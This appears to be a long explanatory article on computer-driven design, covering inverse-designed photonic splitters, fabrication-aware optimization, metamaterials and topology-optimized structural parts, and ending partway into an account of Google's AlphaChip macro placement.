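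ε = ε_glass + β (ε_silicon − ε_glass)

Here ε is the permittivity, which for these materials is the square of the refractive index. It is about 2.1 for glass and 12.2 for silicon, so a cell with β = 0.5 has a permittivity of about 7.1 and an index of about 2.7, values that match neither material.

Each step takes four simulations, one forward and one backward for each of the two wavelengths. The adjoint method uses them to compute the slope for every cell.

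Each slope measures how a little extra silicon in a cell would change the power at the exit. The silicon scatters a weak additional wave, and part of it reaches the exit. The forward simulation gives the strength of the light at the cell, and the backward simulation gives how much of a wave from that cell reaches the exit and with what delay. Suppose the light at the exit has an amplitude of 0.80, which is 64 percent of the input power, and the extra wave arrives with an amplitude of 0.01. If the two are in step, the amplitude rises to 0.81 and the power to 65.6 percent. If they are half a cycle apart, the power falls to 62.4 percent, so the program should remove silicon there instead. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, the power barely changes.

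Left to itself, the search usually ends in a blur of mixtures that no factory can make, so the program has to push each cell toward 0 or 1. A simple way is to maximize

performance − w × (sum of β(1 − β) over all cells)

The penalty β(1 − β) is zero for pure glass or silicon and largest, at 0.25, for an even mixture. The weight w starts at or near zero, so the search can move freely through mixtures, and then grows until the penalty for a mixture outweighs any improvement in performance. Wang and colleagues describe another group's run, which took 210 steps and six to eight hours and applied the factory's limits on small features only in the last 70 steps. The finished devices transmitted more than 94 percent of the light in simulation.

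Another way is to switch to a level-set description, which assigns a height to every point in the design. Points above a set level are silicon, and points below it are glass. As the program changes the heights, the boundaries between the materials move, silicon regions merge and new glass regions open inside them, but every point remains one material or the other.

### The Stanford demultiplexer of 2015

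Piggott and colleagues used a 2.8-micrometer square in a layer of silicon 220 nanometers thick. They specified that more than 90 percent of the light at a wavelength of 1,300 nanometers should leave through one exit and less than 1 percent through the other, with the exits reversed at 1,550 nanometers.

The design process began with an unusual method called "objective first". The program chose light fields that met the specification, even though no arrangement of material could produce them, and then adjusted both the material and the fields to violate the laws of electromagnetism as little as possible. An ordinary gradient search improved the resulting rough pattern, first allowing mixtures of the materials and then using a level-set description of the boundaries between them.

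In the last stage, the program scored the device at ten wavelengths, five around each target. Earlier work had suggested that devices tolerant of a change in wavelength also tolerate errors in their shape. The whole design took about 36 hours on one server with three graphics cards.

The team made the device by drawing its pattern directly with an electron beam, and measured three copies, which performed almost identically. Each lost 2 to 4 decibels, so only 40 to 63 percent of the light reached the correct exit, which received 16 to 50 times as much light as the wrong one. Schul and colleagues list a smaller loss for this device, 1.8 to 2.4 decibels, but that still means at most 66 percent of the light reached the correct exit, far below the target of 90 percent.

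Piggott and colleagues attributed the shortfall to imperfect manufacturing. Microscope images showed that two holes next to the input, each about 100 nanometers wide, were missing. The researchers do not report simulating the pattern without those holes, which would have shown how much of the loss their absence caused.

The simulated fields also partly explain the device. They show that light at both wavelengths follows a fairly narrow path through the pattern, despite the irregular holes around it. They don't show why each edge lies where it does.

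### Why different runs produce different devices

If the 2.8-micrometer square has cells 40 nanometers wide, it contains 4,900 of them. The specification covers only four quantities: the light at the right exit and at the wrong exit for each of the two main wavelengths. While the cells can still hold mixtures, there are therefore at least 4,896 independent ways to make small changes to the pattern without changing any of the four quantities, so the specification leaves most of the pattern's details undetermined.

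Searches that start from different patterns also end at different local optima. *Enhanced Photonic Chip Design via Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques* (Pira, Antony and colleagues, 2025) shows four devices produced by the same software with the same settings. Each combines two modes, which are different ways light can be distributed across a waveguide. In simulation, their peak transmissions were similar, from about 78 to 91 percent, and all occurred near the target wavelength of 1,550 nanometers.

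But the devices differed greatly in the range of wavelengths over which they worked well. For one mode, the range was 84 to 110 nanometers wide in two devices and more than 200 nanometers wide in the others. Pira and colleagues write that there is "no reliable way to discern" which features caused the difference. The objective scored performance at only one wavelength, so the search did not favor a wide range.

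### Progress since 2015

Schul and colleagues compare four silicon splitters from the past decade. Crosstalk is light that ends up at the wrong exit, and a lower figure is better:

| Year | Channels | Spacing | Loss | Crosstalk | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | 250 nm | 1.8–2.4 dB | −11 dB | 2.8 × 2.8 μm |
| 2018 | 3 | 40 nm | 2.3–2.8 dB | −10.7 dB | 5.5 × 4.5 μm |
| 2024 (Google) | 4 | 20 nm | 2–3.3 dB | −19 to −26 dB | 14 × 16 μm |
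| 2025 | 2 | 15 nm | 1.9–3.9 dB | −41 dB | 12 × 12 μm |

The channels have moved much closer together and crosstalk has fallen, but the devices have grown and the losses have not improved. The 2025 device also owes its low crosstalk partly to Bragg gratings, conventional components whose regular rows of ridges reflect a chosen band of wavelengths. Mason, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Wavelength Division Multiplexers Enabled by Co-Optimized Inverse Design*, optimized these gratings together with a computed splitter. Engineers understand Bragg gratings well and can explain what they contribute.

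The method also works for terahertz waves, which are about 100 times as long as those in optical fibers. Digiorgio, Senica and colleagues used the Stanford group's software to design a terahertz splitter in *On-chip, inverse-designed active wavelength division multiplexer at THz frequencies* (2024). The splitter is 200 micrometers on a side, and its design took 105 steps to compute. It sorts frequencies from 2.2 to 3.2 terahertz into three outputs. It can also amplify the signal by a factor of up to about 3.5, because its patterned material is the same as a terahertz laser's.

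The measurements agreed well with simulation at two of the exits. The team could not properly test the third because their laser did not emit the frequencies that exit was meant to receive. Crosstalk was as high as −6 decibels, about a quarter of the power. The objective rewarded light at the correct exit but did not separately penalize light at the wrong ones, which may have contributed to the crosstalk.

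Other groups have computed chip-to-fiber couplers, power splitters and mirrors, as well as devices in diamond, silicon nitride and lithium niobate. *Inverse Design of Integrated Photonic Components for Visible-Light Applications* (2026) presents a splitter for blue and green light and a device that combines two modes of blue light, which transmitted 66 percent of one mode and 90 percent of the other. According to Schul and colleagues, the company Corning used the same method to design a coupler that handles 14 modes of light from a fiber at once.

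### What foundries will manufacture

University laboratories usually draw their patterns with an electron beam, which is precise but slow. Commercial foundries project the whole pattern through a mask using ultraviolet light. This is much faster, but it blurs fine detail.

A foundry therefore sets minimums for the width of lines and gaps, the radius of curves, and the area of islands and holes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the minimums are 90 nanometers for lines and gaps, 0.08 square micrometers for islands, and 0.2 square micrometers for holes. A round hole of that area is about half a micrometer across, so the 100-nanometer holes in the 2015 device would have broken the rule. Schul and colleagues say a design must pass thousands of such checks.

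*Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* (2019) reports the first successful inverse-designed devices from a commercial silicon process. One was a three-channel splitter with gaps of at least 90 nanometers. Three copies had nearly identical transmission, although crosstalk was somewhat higher than in simulation. Across all four types of device, performance varied by about ±0.6 decibels, or roughly 15 percent, between three chips.

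Programs can enforce the foundry's limits during the search or represent designs in a form that always meets them. Starting from a known design also helps. Schul and colleagues cite a study of mode-combining devices in which 87 percent of the designs that began from a working geometry met the foundry's limits, compared with 13 percent of those from conventional topology optimization. Engineers may also find a design easier to understand if it began as a familiar one, depending on how much the search changes it.

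### Why the chip differs from the simulation

Su, Piggott and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact on-chip narrowband three-channel wavelength demultiplexer*, compare the simulated and measured performance of a three-channel splitter. It lost 1.55 decibels in simulation and 2.29 on the chip, so the share of light that got through fell from 70 to 59 percent. Crosstalk was at most about 3 percent in simulation and 8.5 percent on the chip.

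*High-performance 2D 1×N T-junction Wavelength (De)Multiplexer Systems by Inverse Design* (2019) describes a splitter that is the same size as the 2015 device and works at nearly the same wavelengths, but has higher transmission, at 93 and 88 percent. Those figures come only from simulation, as nobody has built the splitter.

Some of the gap comes from small features that disappear or change shape. Light or electrons expose a coating on the silicon, a chemical removes part of the coating, and a plasma etches away the uncovered silicon. Blurring in the exposure rounds corners, closes small holes and can join neighboring pieces. The loss of light depends heavily on where the damage occurs. *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* reports a measured loss of 57 percent from disturbing one small region and 7 percent from a similar disturbance elsewhere.

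Etching too long, or over-etching, makes every hole larger and every strip of silicon narrower, and under-etching does the reverse. *PRISM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that either error can do more harm than scattered errors of the same total size, because it shifts the light's timing in the same direction throughout the device.

For example, a splitter may be designed so that two equal waves arrive at an exit in step. If over-etching lowers the refractive index along both paths by 0.02, and one path is 2.8 micrometers longer than the other, 1,550-nanometer waves arrive 13 degrees out of step and lose about 1 percent of their combined power. If that path is 24 micrometers longer, they arrive 111 degrees out of step and lose about two-thirds. Separating closely spaced wavelengths requires long path differences, so the splitters with the closest channels tend to be the most sensitive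 to such errors.

This kind of error can be hard to detect by comparing copies. *Integrated Silicon Nitride Devices via Inverse Design* (2025) describes three copies of a four-channel splitter that performed very similarly but all differed from the simulation, mainly because of over-etching. Agreement between copies made together shows that the process is consistent, but another factory, or the same one a month later, could etch by a different amount. Google's test of 34 chips is stronger evidence than a test of three.

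### Recovering the lost performance

Zhou and colleagues put a range of devices through a "virtual foundry", a simulation of the manufacturing process with random variations. They then altered the pattern sent to the foundry so that its distortions would bring the printed shape closer to the intended one. One of the hardest cases was a two-wavelength silicon splitter. The table gives the average share of light that reached the correct exit:

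| | First wavelength | Second wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Electron beam | 94.0% | 86.1% |
| Electron beam, corrected pattern | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Ultraviolet light | 21.5% | 13.1% |
| Ultraviolet light, corrected mask | 83.8% | 67.6% |

Without correction, none of the simulated copies reached 80 percent of the designed performance, and only 54 percent did with the corrected mask. Correction worked much better for a waveguide bend. Its transmission fell from 96 to 76 percent under ultraviolet light, and correction restored it to 96 percent.

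Correcting the mask does not require knowing what each part of the pattern does. The program uses the adjoint method to find where a change in shape would affect the light most and concentrates on those places. It also tests each mask under three sets of process conditions.

Larger features made correction more effective. In a splitter 8 micrometers on a side, raising the minimum feature size from 50 to 300 nanometers left the ideal performance at about 99 percent. With a corrected mask, it raised transmission after manufacture from 71 to 91 percent at one wavelength and from 51 to 86 percent at the other.

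These results need checking on real chips. Without a corrected mask, even the version with 300-nanometer features failed in the virtual foundry, while the real splitter from 2019 worked with gaps of 90 nanometers. The virtual process may be harsher than the real one, or the real foundry may have made its own corrections.

Fabrication-aware design includes such errors in the search itself. A worst-case version maximizes

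the smallest of F(as drawn), F(over-etched) and F(under-etched)

where F is the performance of each version. Suppose one pattern transmits 95 percent as drawn but 60 percent when over-etched, while another transmits 90 percent as drawn and at least 85 percent in the other two cases. An ordinary search prefers the first pattern, and a worst-case search prefers the second. For two wavelengths, each step now takes 12 simulations instead of four.

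*Multimode grating couplers via foundry-compliant inverse design* (2026) applies a search over these three versions to couplers, which pass light between a chip and a fiber. The shapes changed modestly. Efficiency with no etching error fell by 5 percent, to 55 percent, but average efficiency stayed near or above 50 percent when features were up to 10 percent too narrow or too wide. At one wavelength, efficiency was 57 percent with over-etching, 63 percent as drawn and 66 percent with under-etching.

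The size of the benefit is less clear because the paper gives two different measures of it. One passage puts the benefit at 25 percent better performance than the ordinary design at a 10 percent error, and another puts it at about 25 percent of the efficiency lost to etching.

### Metamaterials

A metamaterial gets its unusual properties mainly from its internal geometry, not from what it is made of. A metasurface is a thin, flat metamaterial that controls light or radio waves. It consists of many elements, each smaller than the wavelength, whose shapes determine how the wave leaves the surface. Lenses thinner than a hair can work this way.

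Engineers can understand some metasurfaces designed by computer search. In *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface*, Xu, Zha and colleagues (2026) kept the metal in a fixed cross shape and searched only for the resistors, capacitors, inductors and diodes to place in its gaps, so an engineer can analyze the result as an ordinary circuit. They built three surfaces and report that these performed as well as or better than other advanced designs.

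Mechanical metamaterials control how a solid bends, stretches or absorbs an impact. Varagnolo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Optimization of Mechanical Metamaterials via Transferable Representation Learning*, designed sheets of connected four-sided pieces that rotate when someone compresses the sheet. The shape depends on 324 numbers, which set the positions of the corners. The goal was to maximize

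energy absorbed / (highest stress × highest strain)

Stress is the force per unit area, and strain is the sheet's compression as a fraction of its height. An ordinary spring scores 50 percent because its resistance rises steadily from zero. A perfect absorber would score 100 percent by reaching its full resistance at once and holding it. A high score is useful in protective padding, which should absorb as much energy as possible without passing on a large force.

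Fully simulating one design takes about 14 minutes with commercial software, but simulating only its initial stiffness takes less than two milliseconds. The team therefore optimized about 130 designs for various levels of stiffness and made about 30,000 variations of them. They trained a neural network to describe these designs with eight numbers instead of 324, then searched over those eight numbers. After 220 evaluations, the search reached an average efficiency of about 85 percent. A gradient search over all 324 numbers needed about 630 evaluations to match that, and an evolutionary algorithm needed about 8,000.

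The team then made some of the designs and compressed them. The measured stress-strain curves differed from the simulated ones by 5.3 percent on average, and efficiency was 3.1 percentage points lower. These gaps are much smaller than those in many of the optical devices, though the two kinds of measurement are not directly comparable.

Engineers understand the general mechanism. The sheet resists strongly at first, then its pieces rotate and parts buckle, so the stress stays nearly level as compression continues. *Algebraic Language Models for Inverse Design of Metamaterials via Diffusion Transformers* (2025) explains the behavior of computed, 3D-printed shells in similar terms. Some soften as they buckle, and some harden again when their inner surfaces touch.

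But this does not explain why a particular corner moved by a particular amount. The gradient search found good absorbers that differed structurally from those in the neural network's training set, so there is more than one way to produce the same level stress. When Varagnolo and colleagues passed the best of these designs through the network's eight-number description, its efficiency worsened by 14.7 percent. The small displacements lost in this step evidently mattered together, though nobody could explain each one.

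## Load-bearing parts shaped by topology optimization

Optical engineers borrowed the idea of cells partway between silicon and glass from structural engineering, which uses cells partway between metal and empty space. *Topology Optimization via Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022) traces the method to 1988 work by Bendsøe and Kikuchi. Engineers have since used it to shape brackets, car frames and spacecraft parts, many of which look like bones.

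Engineers can usually say what most of the struts in a topology-optimized part do, but they find it harder to determine which of the part's many loads a particular strut is meant to carry.

### Getting the most stiffness from a fixed amount of metal

The program fills the available space with small blocks called finite elements and gives each a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The engineer specifies where the part is held and what forces act on it. The program then solves

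K u = F

where F lists the forces, u lists how far each point moves, and the matrix K does the job of the stiffness in the equation for a spring. The usual objective function is the compliance, which the program minimizes:

C = uᵀ K u, with the total volume of material kept below a set limit

*TOPress* (2023) writes the same quantity as a sum over the elements. Since K u = F, it also equals the sum of each force times the distance its point of application moves. A load of 100 newtons that moves its attachment point by 1 millimeter gives a compliance of 0.1 joules. If the same load moves that point half as far, the compliance is half as large and the part is twice as stiff.

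Extra material never makes such a part less stiff, so without the volume limit the program would fill the whole space.

The stiffness of each element depends on its density:

E = Emin + ρᵖ (E₀ − Emin)

E₀ is the stiffness of solid metal. Emin is a tiny stiffness given to empty elements to keep the equations solvable. The program in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (2020) sets E₀ to 1 and Emin to one billionth.

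The exponent p is usually 3, so an element with half the material has only one eighth of a solid element's stiffness. Suppose two elements side by side share a load, and there is enough metal to fill one of them. If each is half full, their combined stiffness is 1/8 + 1/8, or a quarter of a solid element's. If one is full and the other empty, the combined stiffness is four times as much. With p = 1, the two arrangements would be equally stiff, so the optimization would not favor either. In a flat sheet, a density of one half could mean half the thickness, but nobody can machine a bracket from aluminum at half its normal density.

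The slope for each element is

dC/dρ = −p ρᵖ⁻¹ (E₀ − Emin) uₑᵀ k₀ uₑ

Here uₑ is the movement of the element's corners, and k₀ is its stiffness matrix for a material with E = 1. The product uₑᵀ k₀ uₑ measures how much the load distorts the element. Metal therefore helps most where the distortion is greatest, which an engineer can understand without a computer.

These slopes also take little computation. The adjoint method normally needs two simulations, but *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization* (2026) points out that compliance is self-adjoint. The program can skip the second simulation because it would give the same displacements as the first, apart from a sign.

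The factor ρᵖ⁻¹ pushes the densities toward 0 or 1. For the same distortion, an element with a density of 0.1 has only 1 percent of the slope of a solid one, so at each step the program tends to move material from low-density elements to nearly solid ones. It often uses the optimality criteria method, which continues until a little more material would help equally in every partly filled element.

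A small difference early in the run can determine which of two possible struts remains, so the result is again a local optimum. Programs can reduce this effect by starting with a low exponent p. The 99-line code includes a schedule that raises p from the user's starting value by 0.25 every 25 steps until it reaches 3.

### Filters and the number of struts

Left alone, the program often produces checkerboards, in which solid and empty elements alternate and the solid ones touch only at their corners. Simple finite elements greatly overestimate the stiffness of this pattern, so the search is again exploiting an error in its simulator.

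Engineers prevent it with a filter, which replaces each density with a weighted average of the densities within a set radius. The filter spreads an isolated solid element into a patch of low densities, which provide almost no stiffness because of the exponent. According to *Density and Level Set-XFEM Schemes for Topology Optimization of 3-D Structures* (2014), the filter prevents features smaller than its radius but usually leaves intermediate densities along the edges. A second operation, projection, sharpens the edges by pushing densities above a threshold toward 1 and those below it toward 0. With a common formula and typical settings, 0.6 becomes 0.83 and 0.4 becomes 0.17.

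With a smaller filter radius and finer elements, the program also tends to replace one thick strut with several thin ones. *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, by Ryan McClelland of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, compares two designs for the same part made with different resolution settings. The one with more struts was stiffer but harder to machine. A software setting may therefore be part of the reason a part has nine struts instead of five.

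### Several loads and the limits of the workshop

A spacecraft bracket has to survive strong acceleration from any direction during launch. McClelland's guide gives the example of a bracket holding two components that weigh 5 and 10 kilograms. Adding 20 percent for the bracket itself brings the total to 18 kilograms. Goddard's rules set a preliminary load of about 32 times Earth's gravity for that mass, which is a force of roughly 5,600 newtons. The engineer applies this force along three axes, one at a time.

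The engineer has to enter the force from each direction as a separate load case. If two forces were entered together, the program would combine them into a single diagonal force and could return a strut along that diagonal, which would resist the combined force well but a sideways push badly.

The textbook method adds up the compliance from all the load cases, sometimes with weights:

C = w₁ u₁ᵀ K u₁ + w₂ u₂ᵀ K u₂ + w₃ u₃ᵀ K u₃

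Autodesk's Fusion 360, the software in McClelland's guide, weights all load cases equally and checks the requirements for each. Reversing a force does not change the compliance, so engineers need only one load case per axis. Buckling does depend on the force's direction, so they have to check it separately.

McClelland reports that when a part holds components of very different weights, the program sometimes leaves the mount for the lighter one disconnected from the rest of the part. In a structure that holds a 10-kilogram component and a 0.5-kilogram one, the lighter component exerts 1/20 of the force. Compliance grows with the square of the force, so for equal stiffness the lighter component contributes only 1/400 as much compliance. One remedy is to design the main structure first, freeze it, and run a second search that grows the missing support.

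Some loads move as the shape changes. Fluid pressure, for example, acts on whatever surface is exposed, so *TOPress* recalculates the forces at every step.

Manufacturing adds more limits. A milling cutter must reach every surface in a straight line, and McClelland recommends telling the program to assume a cutter at least 3.2 millimeters wide. For 3D printing, the program limits overhangs and thin sections. McClelland suggests first running the program without manufacturing limits to see the path the load would ideally take. Comparing that design with the final one can show which features result from the manufacturing limits.

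### Generative design

Software companies often sell topology optimization as generative design. The user marks the regions that must stay solid, such as the metal around a bolt, and those that must stay empty, such as the space for a wrench or a beam of light. The software then searches for designs suited to several materials and manufacturing methods and returns a set of candidates. Additive Manufacturing Media's *GM Seat Bracket Made with Autodesk Generative Design Software* describes the software as producing hundreds of options from the user's goals.

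The density method returns one answer to one mathematical problem, while generative design solves many related problems and lets a person choose among the answers. That choice can depend on cost, appearance or habit, which the objective function does not include.

The density method does not learn from data, although NASA and Autodesk describe generative design as artificial intelligence. McClelland told Stephen Holmes, in *Text-to-spaceship*, that topology optimization is the underlying technology of Goddard's parts. The newer addition is a chatbot that turns an engineer's description of the requirements into an input file for the optimizer.

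### Designs that remained demonstrations

The largest well-known example is an airplane wing. Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark optimized the inside of a full-size wing like that of a Boeing 777, using 1.1 billion elements, compared with a few million in earlier programs. *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) reports that the resulting structure has details ranging from tens of meters down to millimeters and strikingly resembles the bone inside a bird's beak.

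The estimated saving was 2 to 5 percent of the mass of current wings, which would cut each airplane's fuel use by about 40 to 200 tonnes a year. The percentage is small compared with those for the brackets below, probably because engineers have spent decades refining airliner wings. Nobody appears to have built the wing. In Cosmos' *Looking to improve aeroplanes, computer designs bird wing*, Aage said it would be very hard to construct with existing technology, but he hoped its curved and diagonal ribs would give engineers ideas.

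Airbus and Autodesk built their best-known part, a partition for the cabin of the A320. According to AI Sweden's *Airbus Partition Wall Generative Design*, it had to hold two folding seats for flight attendants, be no more than an inch thick, have an opening for wide items, and attach to the airplane at only four points. The partition they built is a 3D-printed metal lattice that Airbus says weighed 45 percent, or 30 kilograms, less than current designs. These figures imply that current designs weighed about 67 kilograms and the new one about 37.

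Airbus describes using custom algorithms that imitated cells and bone growth, so the partition probably did not come from the density method. *Nature-based Hybrid Computational Geometry System for Optimizing Component Structure* (Nagy, Zhao and Benjamin, 2017) describes a similar Autodesk system for full-scale industrial components. A program modeled on slime mold grows each structure from a few input numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm varies those numbers to reduce weight and structural weakness. Such a method has no slope for each piece of metal, so it explains even less than the density method about why a particular strut is there.

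In 2020 Airbus was still working toward using a second version. *Airbus Used Generative Design Technology to Improve the A320* (Johnson, 2020) reports that this version was 50 percent lighter than the previous design. A year later, PAX International (2021) reported that a "Bionic Partition" had passed its approval program and was going into new and existing A320s. But that partition came from the Swiss company Bucher, and Aircraft Interiors International describes it as a fiber-composite sandwich panel. There seems to be no record of the printed metal partition in regular airline service.

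The General Motors seat bracket holds seat-belt fasteners to the seat and the seat to the floor. Autodesk says its software produced more than 150 alternatives. GM chose a single piece of stainless steel to replace eight welded pieces, making the bracket 40 percent lighter and 20 percent stronger. But General Motors' *Advanced Software Design Technology Leads GM to Lighter, More Efficient Vehicles* (2018) calls it a proof-of-concept part, and there is no sign that it went into production cars.

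### Parts in use

McClelland calls Goddard's parts "evolved structures", although they are not necessarily designed with an evolutionary algorithm. The usual goal is to maximize stiffness for a given mass. The guide suggests starting with a part mass equal to 20 percent of the mass the part must support, then reducing it, in some cases to 5 percent. If a conventional version exists, the optimized part can usually have a third to a half of its mass.

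*Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) compares designs for a bracket on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope. A designer and an analyst spent two days on the human versions, while the software versions took about an hour each and were stiffer, stronger and easier to make. McClelland reports that development time and cost fell by more than a factor of ten and structural performance more than tripled. These figures come from one example chosen by the method's leading advocate at NASA, so they do not show how much a typical part would gain.

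Still, McClelland told Holmes of more than 60 applications of the method, including one part that saved 3 kilograms. NASA missions cost very roughly a million dollars per kilogram. Popular Science's *NASA is using AI to help design lighter parts* reports that engineers have used such parts in balloon observatories, space-weather instruments and space telescopes. In 2024 McClelland listed Dragonfly, a rotorcraft for Saturn's moon Titan, and Mars Sample Return as planned uses.

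Many of these parts did not need a 3D printer. For an instrument called ALICE, Goddard had the optical bench milled from a single block of metal. McClelland recommends milling for most parts, partly because a milled part in a familiar alloy is the easiest to approve for flight.

Divergent Technologies, a company near Los Angeles, 3D-prints large structures in aluminum alloy, and robots glue the pieces together. Its sister company, Czinger, uses these structures in the 21C, a hybrid sports car with 1,250 horsepower. In ASME's *3D Printing Meets High Performance in Czinger Hypercars*, chief engineer Ewan Baldry describes using topology optimization on the car's structure. The optimized parts include the rear subframe (the largest single component) and the gearbox case.

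The 21C is now on the road in small numbers. Top Gear's *Czinger 21C review* (2025) describes driving a customer's car, one of a planned 80, and SlashGear's *Driving Czinger's $2.7m Hypercar Makes You Feel Like A Fighter Pilot* reports that deliveries have begun. SlashGear's test car had conventional brakes instead of the advertised BrakeNode, which combines the brake caliper with the piece that holds the wheel.

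The savings are harder to establish, since nobody has built a conventional 21C to compare with the real one. In Autocar's *How the Czinger 21C will change car manufacturing for good* (2024), founder Kevin Czinger talks of removing 20 to 40 percent of a structure's mass while keeping or improving its crash performance. Lukas Czinger, the company's president, says the software runs 10,000 loops and reaches the global maximum, where no one could remove a gram without breaking a requirement. But being unable to remove a gram shows only that the design is at a local optimum. A very different shape might still be lighter, and running more loops does not rule that out.

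Bugatti (2024), another Divergent customer, uses printed suspension parts in its Tourbillon, a run of 250 cars with deliveries planned for 2026. It reports that these parts helped make the suspension 45 percent lighter than that of the car's predecessor, the Chiron. However, Bugatti also switched from steel to aluminum and changed the suspension layout, so the optimized shapes do not account for the whole saving.

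By 2026 Divergent's business had mostly moved from cars to defense and aerospace. Long Beach Post's *Weapons builder to open missile frame factory in Long Beach* reports that these sectors supplied 80 percent of the company's income, and that its largest contract was for the middle section of the Tomahawk cruise missile. An Axios reporter watched a missile airframe being printed at the factory and wrote in *America's arsenal of tomorrow* (2026) that each printer could make hundreds a year. These numbers measure the factory's growth better than the spread of topology optimization, because an airframe can be printed without a search having chosen its shape.

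### What an engineer can explain

In 1904 the Australian engineer A. G. M. Michell worked out how light a frame can be if it carries one load and every bar works at the same stress σ. The argument is short. Imagine distorting space slightly, without moving the supports, so that no line stretches or shrinks by more than a fraction ε. Let W be the work the load would do during this imaginary movement. For any frame that carries the load, W equals the sum of each bar's force times its change in length. No bar changes by more than ε times its own length, so

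W ≤ ε × (sum of force × length over all bars) = ε σ V

where V is the total volume of the bars. The last step works because each bar's force is σ times its cross-section. No frame can therefore have a volume below W/(εσ). A frame reaches this minimum if every bar in tension lies along a line that stretches by the full ε, and every bar in compression along one that shrinks by the full ε. Those two directions are always perpendicular, so where tension and compression bars meet, they meet at right angles.

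The simplest example is a downward load P at a distance d from a tall wall. Two bars run from the load to the wall, one sloping up and one sloping down, each at an angle θ from the horizontal. Their volume is

V = P d / (σ sin θ cos θ)

The frame needs the least metal at 45°, where the bars meet at a right angle, and 15 percent more at 30°. A density program given the same load and wall should produce something close to the 45° frame. An engineer can give the reason for that frame's angles, which nobody could do for the bends in NASA's antenna.

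Real parts are more complicated than Michell's ideal frame, which is designed for one load and can contain an unlimited number of very thin bars. No rule as simple as Michell's exists for several loads. In three dimensions, thin closed walls can be stiffer than struts, though coarse elements and minimum-thickness rules often exclude such walls.

Still, engineers at Goddard routinely treat the finished parts as collections of members with functions. McClelland recommends replacing a part's long struts with simple beams in computer models of a whole spacecraft, and inspectors are supposed to check the position and size of every strut. To find good places for bolts early in a project, McClelland gives the program a large area where they might go and sees where the thickest struts reach it. This is a functional decomposition, even though the program didn't use one. It works less well for compact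 parts that have no clear struts.

### The organic look and the missing record

McClelland told NASA that the parts look "somewhat alien and weird" but make sense once people see them in function. Their appearance is arguably misleading, because some of the strangeness serves no purpose. The optimizer builds its shapes from cubes, and smoothing the cubes afterward can leave the struts lumpy. McClelland's guide describes a software command, Cylindrify, that turns a lumpy strut into a plain cylinder. Once enough struts have been converted, a part may look much more like an ordinary truss.

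Companies also have reasons to encourage the strange look. Baldry says it suits an expensive sports car, which is supposed to be visually interesting. Comparisons with bones and slime mold also make good publicity, but resembling a bone does not make a bracket harder to analyze.

A later engineer would need to know why a bracket has the features it does. The calculations for a conventional bracket might show that the designer added a rib because of vibration at launch. An optimized bracket comes with a shape and perhaps a list of loads, but no record of which loads led to which features. A strut may be there because of one load, or because it helps slightly with each of three.

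McClelland's guide mentions one load that could cause such a problem, an accidental kick from an astronaut. A kick would not normally occur during launch, so it gets its own load case. Suppose the optimizer added one small strut because of that load case. Years later, another engineer wants to remove the strut to make room for a cable and tests the change under launch loads only. The strut appears to do nothing, and the engineer cannot tell from the shape alone that it was there for the kick.

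People also make decisions during the process that the final shape does not reveal. The engineer may have generated one support in a second search, or edited struts by hand to make them easier to machine. McClelland advises adjusting the target mass until the design "looks good" in the engineer's judgment. That judgment may be sound, but someone has to write down what looked wrong with the earlier versions.

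The guide tells engineers to document every requirement and its source. This preserves the reasons for the part as a whole, and anyone with the complete list can simulate the loads one at a time to see which struts carry each one. If the list is lost, they have to guess which loads each strut was meant to carry.

The public probably overestimates how mysterious these parts are. The missing record is a real problem, but a mostly avoidable one. The program already calculates how much each load distorts each element before adding the results together. Engineers could save those figures for the final design and total them by strut for each load. A bracket with 12 struts and three load cases would need a table of only 36 numbers.

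## AlphaChip and the dispute over machine-placed chip layouts

In 2021 researchers at Google reported that a program trained by trial and error could lay out part of a computer chip in under six hours, matching or beating the layouts of human engineers. Google later named the program AlphaChip and says it has used the program in several of its own chips. Researchers outside Google tried to reproduce the advantage and could not. The resulting dispute has involved a dismissed employee, a retracted commentary and investigations by two publishers.

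### Macros, cells and wires

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a processor core. Most components in a block are standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple operation such as AND. The rest are macros, much larger ready-made pieces, mainly memories. One public test design, MemPool Group, has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. A netlist records which components connect to which.

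Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Other software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. Long wires waste power and slow signals down, so engineers want the total wire length to be small. Before routing, a program can estimate the length of each connection from the smallest rectangle that contains all its endpoints:

estimated length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

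A connection between points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) has an estimated length of 3 + 5 = 8. The program adds up these estimates for the whole block. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) says the sum tracks the real wire length reasonably well.

Besides keeping wires short, a layout must avoid congestion. Each region of a chip has room for only so many wires, and if too many connections cross it, some wires have to take detours. Signals must also arrive on time, usually before the next tick of the chip's clock. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds and a signal takes 1,050, it arrives 50 picoseconds late. Engineers report the worst such violation and the total of all of them. A few signal paths often determine both numbers, so moving a macro slightly can change them a lot.

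### How AlphaChip places macros

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, treat placement as a game. The program lays a grid over the block and puts down one macro at a time. At each turn a neural network takes in the netlist and the positions of the macros already placed, and gives every free square a probability. After the last macro, a simpler method that treats the connections as springs places the standard cells, which the program has grouped into clusters. Only then does the program calculate the reward:

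R = −(estimated wire length) − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Density measures how crowded the layout is. All three terms are proxies, and none measures timing or power. Individual moves earn no reward, so the program needs many complete layouts to find out which choices tend to lead to a good total. It can try only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. Placing 1,000 clusters on 1,000 squares allows more than 10^2,500 arrangements.

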